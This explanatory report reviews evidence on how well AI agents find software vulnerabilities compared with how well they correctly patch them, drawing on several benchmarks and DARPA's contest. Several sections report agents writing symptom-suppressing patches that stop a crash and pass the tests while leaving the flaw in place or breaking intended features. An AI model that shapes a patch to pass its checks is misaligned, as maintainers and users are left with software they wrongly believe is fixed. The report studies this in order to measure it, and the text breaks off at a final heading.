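# The gap between AI finding problems and AI correctly fixing them

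## What counts as finding a flaw, and what counts as fixing it?

AI systems can now search software, written reasoning and other AI models for mistakes, and developers increasingly ask the same systems to repair what they find. The gap is the difference between how well these systems find problems and how well they correctly fix them. Nearly all of these systems are large language models, which generate text and code, or agents built on them. An agent is a language model with tools for running commands and editing files, so it can carry a task through many steps without help.

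Most of the evidence comes from software security, where a flaw often has an obvious symptom, such as a crash, and public records of its report and repair. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. Finding vulnerabilities helps both attackers and defenders, while patching them mainly helps defenders, as Lbath, Suri and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2026), a survey of what language models have achieved in this field. If finding improves much faster than fixing, software could become less safe for a time.

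### From a flaw to a working repair

Suppose a conference uses a program to print name badges. The program reserves 20 characters of memory for each name and stores the badge number directly after it. A function called `store_name` copies whatever the visitor typed into that space without checking the length. When someone enters a 40-character name, the extra letters overwrite the badge number, and the program crashes a moment later in a different function, `print_badge`, which tries to use that number. The program is invented, but the mistake is very common. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers this mistake, and its first example is a 20-character field for a last name.

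Detection means saying that a flaw exists, such as that this program mishandles long names. Localisation means saying where it is, which here is `store_name`. A system that relies only on the crash report will point to `print_badge` instead. Confirmation means showing that the flaw is real, usually with a proof of concept (PoC), an input or procedure that makes the flaw visible, such as a 40-character name.

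Whether a function has a flaw can depend on the code that calls it. If every name reaches `store_name` through a web form that cuts it to 15 characters, no visitor can cause the overflow. If the program also imports names from a spreadsheet without shortening them, the same unchanged function becomes dangerous. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), a study of the datasets that researchers use to test vulnerability detectors, found almost no functions whose safety a reader could judge without seeing the code that calls them.

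Correction is a change meant to remove the flaw and leave everything else working. In software it goes by the name of a patch. Somebody or something must then check the patch, and whatever delivers that verdict is the oracle. It may be a test, another AI model acting as judge, or a maintainer, the person responsible for a software project who decides which changes to accept. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, put each patch through four automatic checks:

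- The build check shows whether the program still compiles.
- The PoC check shows whether the known bad input still causes the crash.
- Regression tests, which existed before the patch, show whether the change has broken something that used to work.
- The developer's test, which the project's own programmers added along with their fix, shows whether the program now behaves as they wanted on inputs close to the bad one.

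Three patches for the badge program, all of which compile, show why the choice of oracle matters. In this example, the old tests contain only short names, and the organisers want long names shortened on the badge.

| Patch | PoC (40-character name) | Regression tests | Developer's test | State of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print_badge` skips any badge whose number looks wrong | No crash | Pass | Fail | Names still overwrite badge numbers |
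| `store_name` refuses long names with an error | No crash | Pass | Fail | Overflow gone, but some visitors get no badge |
| `store_name` shortens long names to fit | No crash | Pass | Pass | Overflow gone, everyone gets a badge |

Skipping the bad badges is symptom suppression, which removes the visible failure but leaves its cause in place. It may even make matters worse, since an overwritten number that happens to look valid will now produce a wrong badge without warning. Agents do write such patches. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that guarded the line where an interpreter for the Ruby language crashed but didn't fix the compiler code that caused the crash. Refusing long names is a subtler failure, because it does close the hole. Le and colleagues give a real example from the PHP language, where a defensive patch stopped a crash by rejecting inputs that the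 language is supposed to accept.

Researchers in automated program repair, the older field that studies software which patches software, call a patch plausible if it passes a stated set of tests. A correct patch makes the program do what it is supposed to in every situation it will meet, and no finite set of tests covers all of those. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, add that oracles also sometimes reject correct patches. For example, a developer's test for the badge program might require a shortened name to end in three dots, and so reject a good patch that ends it in a full stop. More tests catch more bad patches, but they may also reject some good ones.

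Checking a patch is therefore a separate skill from writing one, and Lbath and colleagues rate the two separately. In their scheme, a checker must accept correct patches and reject wrong ones, including those that pass the tests. The maintainer must then release the patch and users must install it. The organisers' laptop runs the old badge program until they do, and in large organisations, installing a patch on 90% of machines can take more than six months.

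The same vocabulary works outside software with small adjustments. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) applies it to solutions of mathematics problems. Detection is recognising that a solution is wrong, localisation is naming the first wrong step, and correction is producing a solution that reaches the right answer. The oracle is the known answer. When the flawed object is an AI model, searching for inputs that make it behave badly is called red-teaming, and the correction is usually more training. Localisation may then have no clear counterpart, because the bad behaviour may not come from any one part of the model.

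### Four rates and one identity

Suppose a larger program contains 100 flaws. An AI system files 80 reports, and 60 of them describe distinct, real flaws. Its precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of existing flaws that it reported, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The system then writes correct patches for 30 of the 60 flaws it found. Its conditional fix rate, the share of found flaws that it fixes correctly, is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Its end-to-end rate, the share of all flaws that it both finds and correctly fixes without help, is 30 out of 100, or 30%.

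Write *N* for the number of flaws that exist, *F* for the number found, and *C* for the number found and then correctly fixed. Then

*C/N = (F/N) × (C/F)*

or, in words, **end-to-end rate = recall × conditional fix rate**.

Because the two factors multiply, a high rate on one cannot make up for a low rate on the other. A system that finds 20 of the 100 flaws and fixes 18 of those has a conditional fix rate of 90%. A system that finds 90 and fixes 18 of them has a find rate of 90%. The makers of either system could truthfully advertise its 90% rate, but both systems leave 82 flaws in the program. A system that finds 60 flaws and fixes 60% of them repairs 36, twice as many as either of the others.

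Precision matters to the people who read the reports, although it does not appear in the identity. Maintainers lose time on each false report, and a system that "fixes" a nonexistent flaw changes working code.

The term "true positive rate" is used for two different measures. Statistics textbooks use it for recall, but *Evaluating Bug Finders*, a paper by Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues from the US standards agency NIST, uses it for precision. So does *About this dashboard* (2026), the glossary for the AI company Anthropic's public tally of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. It defines the rate as the share of findings reviewed by outside security firms that proved real. This rate doesn't measure how many flaws Claude missed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix. Anthropic describes the number of patches as a more reliable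 but slow measure of impact.

High recall can also mislead. A finder that flags every piece of code has 100% recall but no skill. Testing on pairs, each containing a flawed piece of code and its repaired version, avoids this problem if the finder gets credit only for flagging the flawed version and not the repaired one. NIST's researchers call this discrimination. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that language models score poorly on such pairs because they tend to give the same answer for both versions.

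Nobody can compute recall on real software, though, because nobody has a complete list of its flaws. According to Delaitre and colleagues, an ideal test set would be large and realistic, and all its flaws would be known, but evaluators can have any two of these, not all three. Production code is large and realistic, but its flaws aren't fully known. Published vulnerabilities in real programs are realistic and known, but there are too few of them. Planted flaws are plentiful and known, but they tend to be easier than real ones. Recall and end-to-end rates therefore come from benchmarks, which are sets of prepared test tasks, while reports from the field give precision and a count of repairs.

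### Why the two abilities are hard to compare

Detection and repair are seldom scored on the same test, so subtracting a repair score from a detection score doesn't reliably measure the gap.

A system asked to fix a flaw usually starts with more information than one asked to find it. This is an old issue in program repair, where tools traditionally locate the fault, write a patch and then check it. *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2018) showed that researchers were ranking repair tools against one another even though some had to search for the fault and at least one was told in advance which part of the program contained it. Newer benchmarks make the difference explicit. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has a patch-only setting, in which the agent receives a working proof of concept and the crash log, and an end-to-end setting, in which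 it receives only the code and the means to build it. Tests of finding also differ. In the earlier *CyberGym* (2025), agents read a description of the vulnerability and have to produce an input that triggers it, which is closer to confirming a flaw than discovering one.

The flaws a system finds are probably easier, on average, than the ones it misses. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023), in *SATE VI Report*, observed this in conventional analysis tools, which found simple bugs more readily than complex ones. If simple bugs are also easier to repair, the conditional fix rate will overstate how well the system would fix the full set of flaws. Suppose 50 of 100 flaws are easy and 50 are hard, and the system finds 40 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. It can fix 90% of easy flaws and 40% of hard ones. Of the 50 flaws it found, it fixes 36 plus 4, a conditional fix rate of 80%. Given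 all 100 flaws, it would fix 45 plus 20, or 65%. Both rates are accurate, but only the 80% can be multiplied by recall (50%) to get the true end-to-end rate of 40%. Multiplying recall by the patch-only score of 65% gives 32.5%, which is too low.

The identity also assumes that detection comes before correction. This holds for vulnerability reports but can fail for written answers, because a model that reworks a problem from scratch may replace a wrong answer with a right one without noticing the error. Li found signs of this in older, weaker models. The model that recognised the fewest of its own errors corrected as large a share of its errors as the others did.

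Every fix rate depends on the oracle, the check used to decide whether a patch is correct. Suppose a system finds 50 of 100 flaws and writes patches that pass the tests for 40 of them, but inspection shows that only half of those 40 are correct. Its end-to-end fix rate is 40% by the tests and 20% by inspection. If a paper reports a rate without naming the oracle, readers can't tell which kind it is. Wu and colleagues raise a related problem with denominators, since "correct" can refer to a share of the patches that already passed some tests or to a share of all the tasks attempted.

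### Three meanings of "the gap"

Writers on this subject use the word "gap" for at least three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The *ability gap*, the most literal meaning of the gap, is the difference between how well a system finds flaws and how well it fixes the same flaws. In software, contrary to what people expect, systems often do better at fixing. On the benchmark that Shi and colleagues built, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a passing patch for 87% of vulnerabilities when given the PoC, but triggered a crash in only 68% of tasks when given only the code. The comparison is uneven, for the reasons above, and the crashes often came from a different flaw than the one the benchmark was built around.

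The *correctness gap* is the difference between a fix that passes the tests and one that is correct. It concerns only repair, so it can be wide even for a system that has never been used to find flaws. In Shen and colleagues' evaluation, the three best agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks, but solved only about half once the checks covered related inputs and normal behaviour. The benchmark deliberately consists of vulnerabilities whose cause lies away from the crash, so the drop might be smaller on an ordinary mix of bugs.

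The *repair backlog* is the difference between the number of flaws reported and the number repaired. It depends on projects and the people who run them as much as on AI. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed between 5% and 26% of the flaws that large reporting programmes sent them in bulk, and one of those programmes predates language models. The share may be low because the patches were bad, because nobody wrote any, or because maintainers haven't got to the reports yet. The backlog can also grow while the ability gap shrinks. When an AI system gets better at finding vulnerabilities, its finding ability moves closer to its patching ability, but it also sends maintainers more reports than they can handle.

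## Given the same vulnerability, do AI agents find it or fix it more reliably?

On most benchmarks that test both, AI agents fix a vulnerability they are shown more often than they find one themselves. The gap is largest when automatic tests decide whether a patch counts as a fix. It has been shrinking because agents have improved much faster at finding than at fixing since 2025.

### 920 vulnerabilities, with and without a head start

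The largest of these tests is CyberGym-E2E, which Shi and colleagues built from 920 real vulnerabilities in 139 open-source projects. They come from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers, programs that feed odd inputs to software until something breaks. Finding a vulnerability means searching a very large program for a small mistake, since the median project has about 600,000 lines of code and the median fix by developers changes seven lines in one file.

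The agent has 90 minutes and $10 of model use for each task. The crash log that the agent receives with the PoC in the patch-only setting names the exact file and line where the program failed and the chain of function calls that led there. In the end-to-end setting it has neither, although its instructions do tell it that a vulnerability exists. Its work then goes through four checks in order:

1. The agent's own PoC crashes the original program.
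2. The patched program no longer crashes on that input.
3. The patched program still passes the project's existing tests.
4. The patch also stops the crash from the benchmark's own PoC.

An agent succeeds if it passes the first three checks. The fourth check shows whether it fixed the intended flaw or a different one in the same program. The conditional fix rate in the last column is the share of tasks that passed the third check divided by the share that passed the first.

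| Model | Patch-only | Found a flaw (check 1) | Found and patched it (check 3) | Patched the intended flaw (check 4) | Conditional fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First 615 tasks* | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 18.1% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% | 69% |
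| *All 920 tasks* | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending cap | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% | 94% |

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 patched 82.3% of the vulnerabilities when it was given the proof of concept and the log, but without them it found and patched a flaw in only 19.2% of tasks. Shi and colleagues concluded that discovery is the main bottleneck. GPT-5.4's two scores were much closer, at 87.1% and 65.9%. Most of the change came from better finding, since the best finding score more than doubled between the two groups of models, while the best patch-only score rose by about five points.

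GPT-5.4's conditional fix rate is 97%, ten points above its patch-only rate. This is more likely a selection effect than a sign that a ready-made PoC makes the model worse at patching. In the end-to-end setting, the agent repairs only flaws it managed to find, which are probably the easier ones, and any flaw in the program counts. The patch also has to stop only the agent's own PoC. Finding the bug may also help the agent fix it, since an agent that has just worked out how to trigger a bug knows the surrounding code. Opus 4.5's conditional fix rate was lower than its patch-only rate, at 77% against 82%. More than half of its runs hit the spending cap, so it may sometimes have found a flaw and had no money left to fix it.

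GPT-5.4 patched the intended flaw in 87.1% of tasks and found it in 22.2%. The 22.2% understates its ability to find a particular flaw, because the agent could stop at the first flaw it met and wasn't told which one counted. The 67.9% overstates that ability, because it counts any crash. If GPT-5.4 kept looking, its rate of finding a particular flaw would probably be between the two.

A larger budget improves finding far more than fixing. When Shi and colleagues removed the spending cap for Opus 4.6, its finding rate rose from 39.7% to 66.3%, but its patch-only rate rose by less than two percentage points. A low finding score can therefore mean that the agent ran out of budget during a long search. Memorisation seems to matter little. Without the cap, Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a third of the tasks, whether the vulnerability became public before or after its training data ended.

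All of these flaws are memory errors in C and C++ programs. A crash usually reveals a memory error, but not other kinds of flaw, such as a missing permission check.

### Bug bounties and smart contracts

Two smaller benchmarks cover other kinds of flaw, and both can give the fixer a written description of the problem. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 vulnerabilities in 25 real systems for which organisations had paid rewards to outside researchers. One let any user of a web platform delete another user's project, because the code never checked who owned it. Each vulnerability has three tasks. In the detection task, the agent must find any vulnerability and prove it with a working attack. In the exploit task, it receives the details of a particular flaw and only has to prove it. In the patch task, it receives those details and must fix the flaw.

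Agents had up to three attempts at each task. The best at detection, OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model, succeeded on 12.5% of detection tasks, 47.5% of exploit tasks and 90% of patch tasks. The agent had a description of the flaw for the exploit and patch tasks but not for detection, which helps explain the gap between detection and patching. Even with the same description, it scored 42.5 percentage points higher on patching flaws than on exploiting them.

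That wasn't true of every agent. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a simple agent, which detected 5% of the flaws, exploited 67.5% and patched 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once it knew about a flaw, it patched it slightly less often than it exploited it. The tools seem to matter a lot. The o3 model patched 90% of the flaws when run in Codex CLI, which comes with tools for reading and editing code, and only 35% in the simple agent. Codex CLI also refused some requests on safety grounds, about 14% of them with o3, and these refusals were probably more common on tasks that asked for an attack. These models are from early 2025, so the scores themselves are now mainly of historical interest.

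EVMbench tests AI agents on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released it in February 2026, with 120 vulnerabilities from 40 code audits. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that the benchmark's best agent detected 45.6% of the vulnerabilities and that the best exploit score, on a smaller selection, was 72.2%. In the patching tasks, GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of vulnerabilities when given a hint about which mechanism was broken. EVMbench's makers concluded that discovery is "the primary bottleneck".

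The 45.6% and 90.2% scores are not directly comparable, however, because the first is the best agent's score without help and the second is a single model's score with a hint. The detection score also measures only recall, so it doesn't penalize agents for reporting flaws that don't exist.

Peng and colleagues repeated the detection test with 26 combinations of model, settings and agent software. Their best result, 47.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, was close to the original one, but the ranking of the models changed considerably. They then collected 22 real attacks that took place after the models were released, so no model could have seen them in training. The best agent detected 13 of the 20 flaws it was graded on. However, when five agents each tried all 22 cases, none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable attack.

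Peng and colleagues argue that this contradicts the claim about discovery. It does for attackers, who evidently faced a second hard step after finding a vulnerability. It has little bearing on defenders, because Peng and colleagues didn't test patching. They left it out because the 90.2% result suggested to them that patching is hard mainly because finding the vulnerability is hard. The only evidence from EVMbench that repair is easy after discovery is therefore that one experiment with hints.

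### DARPA's contest

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, is the largest contest so far in finding and fixing software flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on well-known C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of a flaw earned up to two, so teams had good reason to work on repair.

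Published figures for the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge differ because the organisers corrected the number of planted flaws. The award ceremony slides (Carney, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*) show that the teams found 54 of 70 flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). An editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reduces the total to 63, which raises the rates to 86% and 68%. The page also mentions "63 challenges", but 63 is the number of flaws, and there were 53 challenge projects, 48 of which counted towards the score. The page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams identified, but it is a share of all planted flaws. The teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they identified.

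*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Cen Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the later and more thorough account, drawing on the contest's database and the teams' code. It revises the count of real, unplanted flaws from 18 to 25.

| Round and type of flaw | Found | Patched | Patched, as a share of found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal 2024, 59 planted flaws | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) | 68% |
| Final 2025, 63 planted flaws | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) | 80% |
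| Final 2025, real flaws, first count | 18 | 11 | at most 61% |
| Final 2025, real flaws, later count | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These totals combine all the teams, and a flaw counts as found if any team found it, so the 80% isn't the share of found flaws that any one system fixed. One team, 42-b3yond-6ug, had the second-highest score for proving flaws but earned few points for patches because of a bug in the software that submitted them. Some of the contest's gap between finding and fixing was therefore unrelated to the AI models' ability.

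The systems did worse on real flaws than on planted ones. In DARPA's first count, they found six real flaws in C projects and patched none, although the maintainers of one project had already found and fixed theirs in parallel. In Java projects, they found twelve and supplied eleven patches. Three of those patches came without a proof, so some may not match any of the twelve flaws. The lack of C patches is weak evidence that AI systems can't repair C code, because there were only six real flaws and the teams did about equally well in both languages on planted ones.

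Cen Zhang and colleagues also ran simpler tools on the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. An ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, triggered 34 of them (54%). Claude Code, a general coding agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then tried to repair each flaw, given the PoC and crash log. Its patches passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws (84%), but two human reviewers accepted them for only 33 (52%). The fuzzer therefore found about as many flaws as this early 2025 agent correctly fixed, although fixing looks well ahead if judged by the automatic checks alone. The organisers had deliberately made many of the C flaws easy for a fuzzer to find, which favours the fuzzer in this comparison.

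Individual projects show that neither finding nor fixing a flaw guarantees the other. Several teams detected the seven planted flaws in Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, but no team patched any of them. Four flaws in the PDF library PDFBox went unpatched because no system ever triggered them. In the network tool shadowsocks, the same mistake appeared five times in one long function, and three teams patched instances they had never proved, because a repair for one pointed to the others.

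### How much of the lead comes from the crash log?

CyberGym-E2E ran the same agents on the same tasks with and without a crash log, but the agents without the log also had no PoC and had to find a flaw for themselves. None of these studies varied the log alone, so its separate effect is unknown. It should be large, though. In the badge program from the previous section, `print_badge` would appear in the log, and the agent would have to trace the bad number back to `store_name`, which is much less work than reading the whole program for anything suspicious. A patch-only score measures how well an agent repairs a flaw after someone else has done the detection and much of the localisation.

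An agent that finds a flaw by itself also gets a crash log from its PoC and can pass it on, so a fixer in real life would often have one. The patch-only score is a reasonable estimate of how well agents fix flaws that somebody has already proved exist, but it is a misleading measure of how well they would fix flaws in an unexamined program.

The contest offers some evidence that the quality of the log matters. Cen Zhang and colleagues report that the laboratory agents succeeded mainly where the crash report pointed directly to the cause and the fix was standard, such as adding a missing length check. Neither the contest systems nor the laboratory agents produced a valid patch for seven Java flaws. Four of these were infinite loops, which leave little trace of where the program went wrong. Some of the seven were also harder to reason about, so poor logs may only partly explain the failures.

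A written description seems to help about as much as a log. The 90% scores on BountyBench and EVMbench came from agents that had descriptions or hints. PatchEval, a benchmark of published vulnerabilities, also supplies a description, and Lbath and colleagues cite results of 81% to 84% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the patch-only scores in CyberGym-E2E. The fixer's advantage probably comes from having good information about the flaw, whatever its form.

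The best test of repair without such information also uses the newest models. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted vulnerabilities in real projects to make 250 tasks in eight programming languages. The agent receives the code and a description of what the system does and whom it must be safe against, but it isn't told what kind of flaw is present, where it is, or how many places need repair. To pass, its patch must block the prepared attacks and keep the program's existing functions working. An agent that fixes only some occurrences of a repeated mistake fails the task.

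Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of the time on a single attempt, followed by Muse Wonder at 66.1%, Gemini 4 Argon at 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 64.2%. With four attempts at each task, Opus 5.5 passed 79.2% at least once, so its failures are partly due to chance, and an agent that could tell which of its attempts were good would do better. All but 20 of the 250 tasks were solved by at least one of the eleven agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 57.6% at about four cents an attempt.

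Agents can clearly succeed without the crash log in most of these cases. The scores are perhaps 15 to 25 points below those for described flaws, but this is only a rough measure of the effect of the missing information, because the models, the flaws and the strictness of the checks all differ. The flaws are also planted, which probably makes them easier to find. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not score detection separately, so an agent that failed might have missed the flaw, or found it and repaired it badly.

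### Is finding the bottleneck?

Shi and colleagues' figures suggest that finding vulnerabilities limits the end-to-end rate more than patching them does, for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Perfect patching would have raised Opus 4.5's rate from 19.2% to only 24.9%, because it can't patch what it doesn't find. Perfect finding would have raised it to about 82%, its patch-only rate. For GPT-5.4, the newer model, the difference is much smaller: perfect patching would add two percentage points and perfect finding about 21.

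This calculation treats every patch that passes the tests as correct. In the contest study, only 62% of Claude Code's passing patches survived human review. If the same share of GPT-5.4's passing patches were correct, its end-to-end rate would fall from 65.9% to about 41%. Perfect patching would then raise the rate to 68%, and perfect finding only to 54%, so fixing would be the bottleneck. Perfect patching and perfect finding would help GPT-5.4 equally if about 78% of its passing patches were correct. For Opus 4.5, that figure is about 30%.

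The 62% comes from an older model and a different set of flaws, and GPT-5.4 may well do better. The break-even points still show that finding flaws is the bottleneck for a model that finds as few as Opus 4.5 did under its spending cap, almost regardless of how good its patches are. For a model that finds flaws in two thirds of programs, which step is the bottleneck depends on the quality of the patches that pass the tests.

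### When each ability arrived in practice

Benchmarks use preselected flaws. Lbath and colleagues instead looked at what AI systems had done in real software, and recorded when AI first reached each level of performance on each task. They call a system capable when most of the results it delivers are valid, and expert when its results are valid as often as a human expert's, or about nine times in ten if nobody has published a figure for experts. The dates below cover work on a given target with no human intervention.

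| Task | Capable | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Patching them | October 2025 | September 2026 |

The first date for finding comes from the XBOW agent. Of its 886 closed reports to bug bounty programmes, 72% proved genuine. The second comes from a system for Android apps, where 97% of the vulnerabilities it reported were confirmed. The first date for patching is when Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and the second comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching service for selected partners.

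In Lbath and colleagues' results, finding comes first, by four months at the lower level and about a year at the higher one, but on the benchmarks agents are better at fixing. These results are compatible because Lbath and colleagues measure precision, while the benchmarks mostly measure how many of a known set of flaws an agent can deal with. An AI system's reports can be very reliable even if it misses most of the flaws that exist.

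The thirteen months between AI reaching expert level at finding vulnerabilities and at patching them probably overstate the difference in ability. Lbath and colleagues think the date for patching is late partly because the share of patches that are correct is seldom published. Patches from systems under close human direction had already reached expert level by the middle of 2025. The lead at the lower level is also uncertain. Excluding results that rest only on a developer's own claim moves the date for unattended finding from June to August 2025 and reduces its lead over patching to about two months.

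The evidence for patching is also of a weaker kind. Independent parties have confirmed the best results for finding, whereas the best results for patching come from organisations describing their own systems, though with details that others can check. A working PoC is enough to confirm a vulnerability, but it is harder to confirm that a patch removed the cause and broke nothing. The Defense Factory's expert rating is based on its users reversing only 0.53% of its fixes. People reverse a patch when they notice it causing problems, and a patch that fixes only part of a vulnerability may cause none until someone attacks it.

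## How many AI patches that pass the tests are correct?

In PHP, a programming language for websites, the function `range()` returns the list of values between two endpoints. PHP gives each type of data a code number, and `range()` used to check whether both endpoints were text by adding their codes. Some pairs of different types have the same total as two pieces of text, much as 5 + 7 equals 6 + 6, so the function would try to read other data as text and crash.

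Le and colleagues compare two repairs. The developers' own patch replaces the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch keeps the sum and raises an error just before the crash if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP allows programmers to mix a number with a digit in quotation marks, so `range(9.9, '0')` should convert the '0' to a number and return a list of numbers. The developers' patch does this, while the defensive patch raises an error. Only the test that the developers added with their fix, which checks the output of that exact call, distinguishes the two patches.

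The defensive patch fixes the vulnerability but breaks a feature, like the badge patch that rejected long names. Other patches pass the tests but leave the vulnerability in place. Some studies count both kinds as wrong, and others look for only one. In the studies with a stricter second check, about half to two thirds of the patches that passed the first tests also passed the second check.

### Three models on 112 bugs

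Le and colleagues collected 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects (62 in Go, 25 in C or C++ and 25 in Rust). They kept a bug only if the project's developers had added or changed a test when fixing it and their patch passed all four checks. They ran each PoC ten times because some crashes happen only occasionally. The agent received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the PoC. Only the model changed between runs.

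| Model | PoC | Regression tests | Developer's test | PoC-passing patches that fail the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (33%) |

Opus 4.7's patches passed the PoC check on nearly every bug in the benchmark but failed the developer's test on about two in five. The regression tests hardly distinguish good patches from bad ones, and even a patch that changed nothing would normally pass them.

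Le and colleagues conclude that models are improving faster at suppressing symptoms than at writing patches that satisfy the developers. Their figures support this only in part. Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the developer's-test rate rose more than the PoC rate, by 17 percentage points compared with 12.5. But the PoC rate had less room to rise, and its failures fell by more than half, while failures on the developer's test fell by less than a third. Each model ran only once, so differences of a few points may be chance.

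In the Go projects, where the PoC is a short, readable program, giving it to the agent made crash-stopping patches less trustworthy. With the PoC, Sonnet 4.0 stopped the crash in 59 of 62 cases, up from 43 without it, but the number of patches that passed the developer's test rose only from 26 to 30. As a result, the share of crash-stopping patches that failed the developer's test went from 40% to 49%. An agent that knows how its patch will be checked can probably write one that passes without understanding the bug. In C and C++, where the PoC was usually an opaque file and the agent already had a crash log, adding the PoC made no difference to how often patches stopped the crash or passed the developer's test.

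### When the test is wrong and the patch is right

A developer's test can reject a sound patch, as happened with the badge patch that ended shortened names in a full stop. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) also use developers' tests to judge patches, for 209 vulnerabilities from 20 projects. They observe that such tests can encode the developers' preferred repair strategy and even their coding style. Two of the researchers worked on both papers, so the papers are not independent support for the method.

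Le and colleagues describe a correct patch that an evaluation scored as wrong. An agent fixed a flaw in Fiber, a Go web framework, and then updated the project's tests to cover the fix. The developers had edited the same test file in their own fix. When the evaluation software tried to insert the developers' test, the two sets of edits conflicted, so the test never ran and the software recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected about 32% of cases in one complete run. Le and colleagues now prevent them by restoring the original test files before adding the developers' test, but a test that runs as intended can still reject a correct patch.

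*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 230 vulnerabilities in Python, JavaScript and Go that evaluators can run and test. It checks each patch with a security test, which tries the known attack, and with tests of normal functions. Some of the security tests had the same fault, accepting only particular ways of fixing the flaw, and PatchEval's maintainers revised them in July 2026. The best system at launch repaired 23.0% of the vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 83.9% on the revised version. The rise reflects both better models and fairer tests, so we can't tell from it how many good patches the old tests rejected.

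*CVE-Bench*, a much smaller benchmark of Python vulnerabilities, gives a rough idea of how much overly strict tests lower scores. Five of its tests had rejected valid alternative fixes, and correcting them raised the agents' scores by three to seven percentage points. If the developers' tests in Le and colleagues' study rejected valid fixes about as often, Opus 4.7's score would rise from 60.7% to between 64% and 68%, and the share of its crash-stopping patches that are correct would rise from 67% to between 71% and 75%. The objection therefore weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, unless the tests in that study reject valid fixes far more often than those in *CVE-Bench* did.

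The true rate of correct patches could be lower or higher than the 60.7% developer's-test rate. Le and colleagues call that rate a lower bound, which it would be if every patch that passed were correct, but they also warn that some of the tests are incomplete. The 90.2% PoC rate is a firmer upper limit, since a patch that doesn't stop the known crash can hardly be correct.

Tests can also be flawed or missing. *ExploreRepair* (2026), a study of a newer repair system, dropped up to five of the 40 vulnerabilities in a C and C++ benchmark because their security tests passed on the unrepaired program, so an agent could have passed them without changing any code. Of PatchEval's 230 vulnerabilities, only 176 have both a security test and a set of ordinary unit tests, so a pass doesn't mean the same thing for every task.

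Even careful readers can't always tell whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues review PatchDiff, an audit of 877 AI patches for ordinary, mostly non-security bugs. All the patches had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. Running all of the projects' available tests exposed 68 wrong patches, or 8%. The auditors then generated new inputs and compared each patched program with the developers' version. They found suspicious differences in 260 patches, 215 of which the fuller set of tests had not caught. Of 77 patches they examined by hand, 22 were wrong, four were right and 51 remained uncertain. A difference from the developers' version doesn't prove an error, because the intended behaviour may be unclear or the developers' fix may have changed something by accident.

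Comparing a patch with the text of the developers' fix is an even worse check. Shi and colleagues found that many successful patches in CyberGym-E2E repair the same cause in a different place from the developers' fix, and that grading by similarity would reject most legitimate fixes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, which studied tools that copy known fixes into other versions of a program. Requiring an exact match undercounted sound adaptations, especially where the two versions differed most.

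### Patches that leave the hole open

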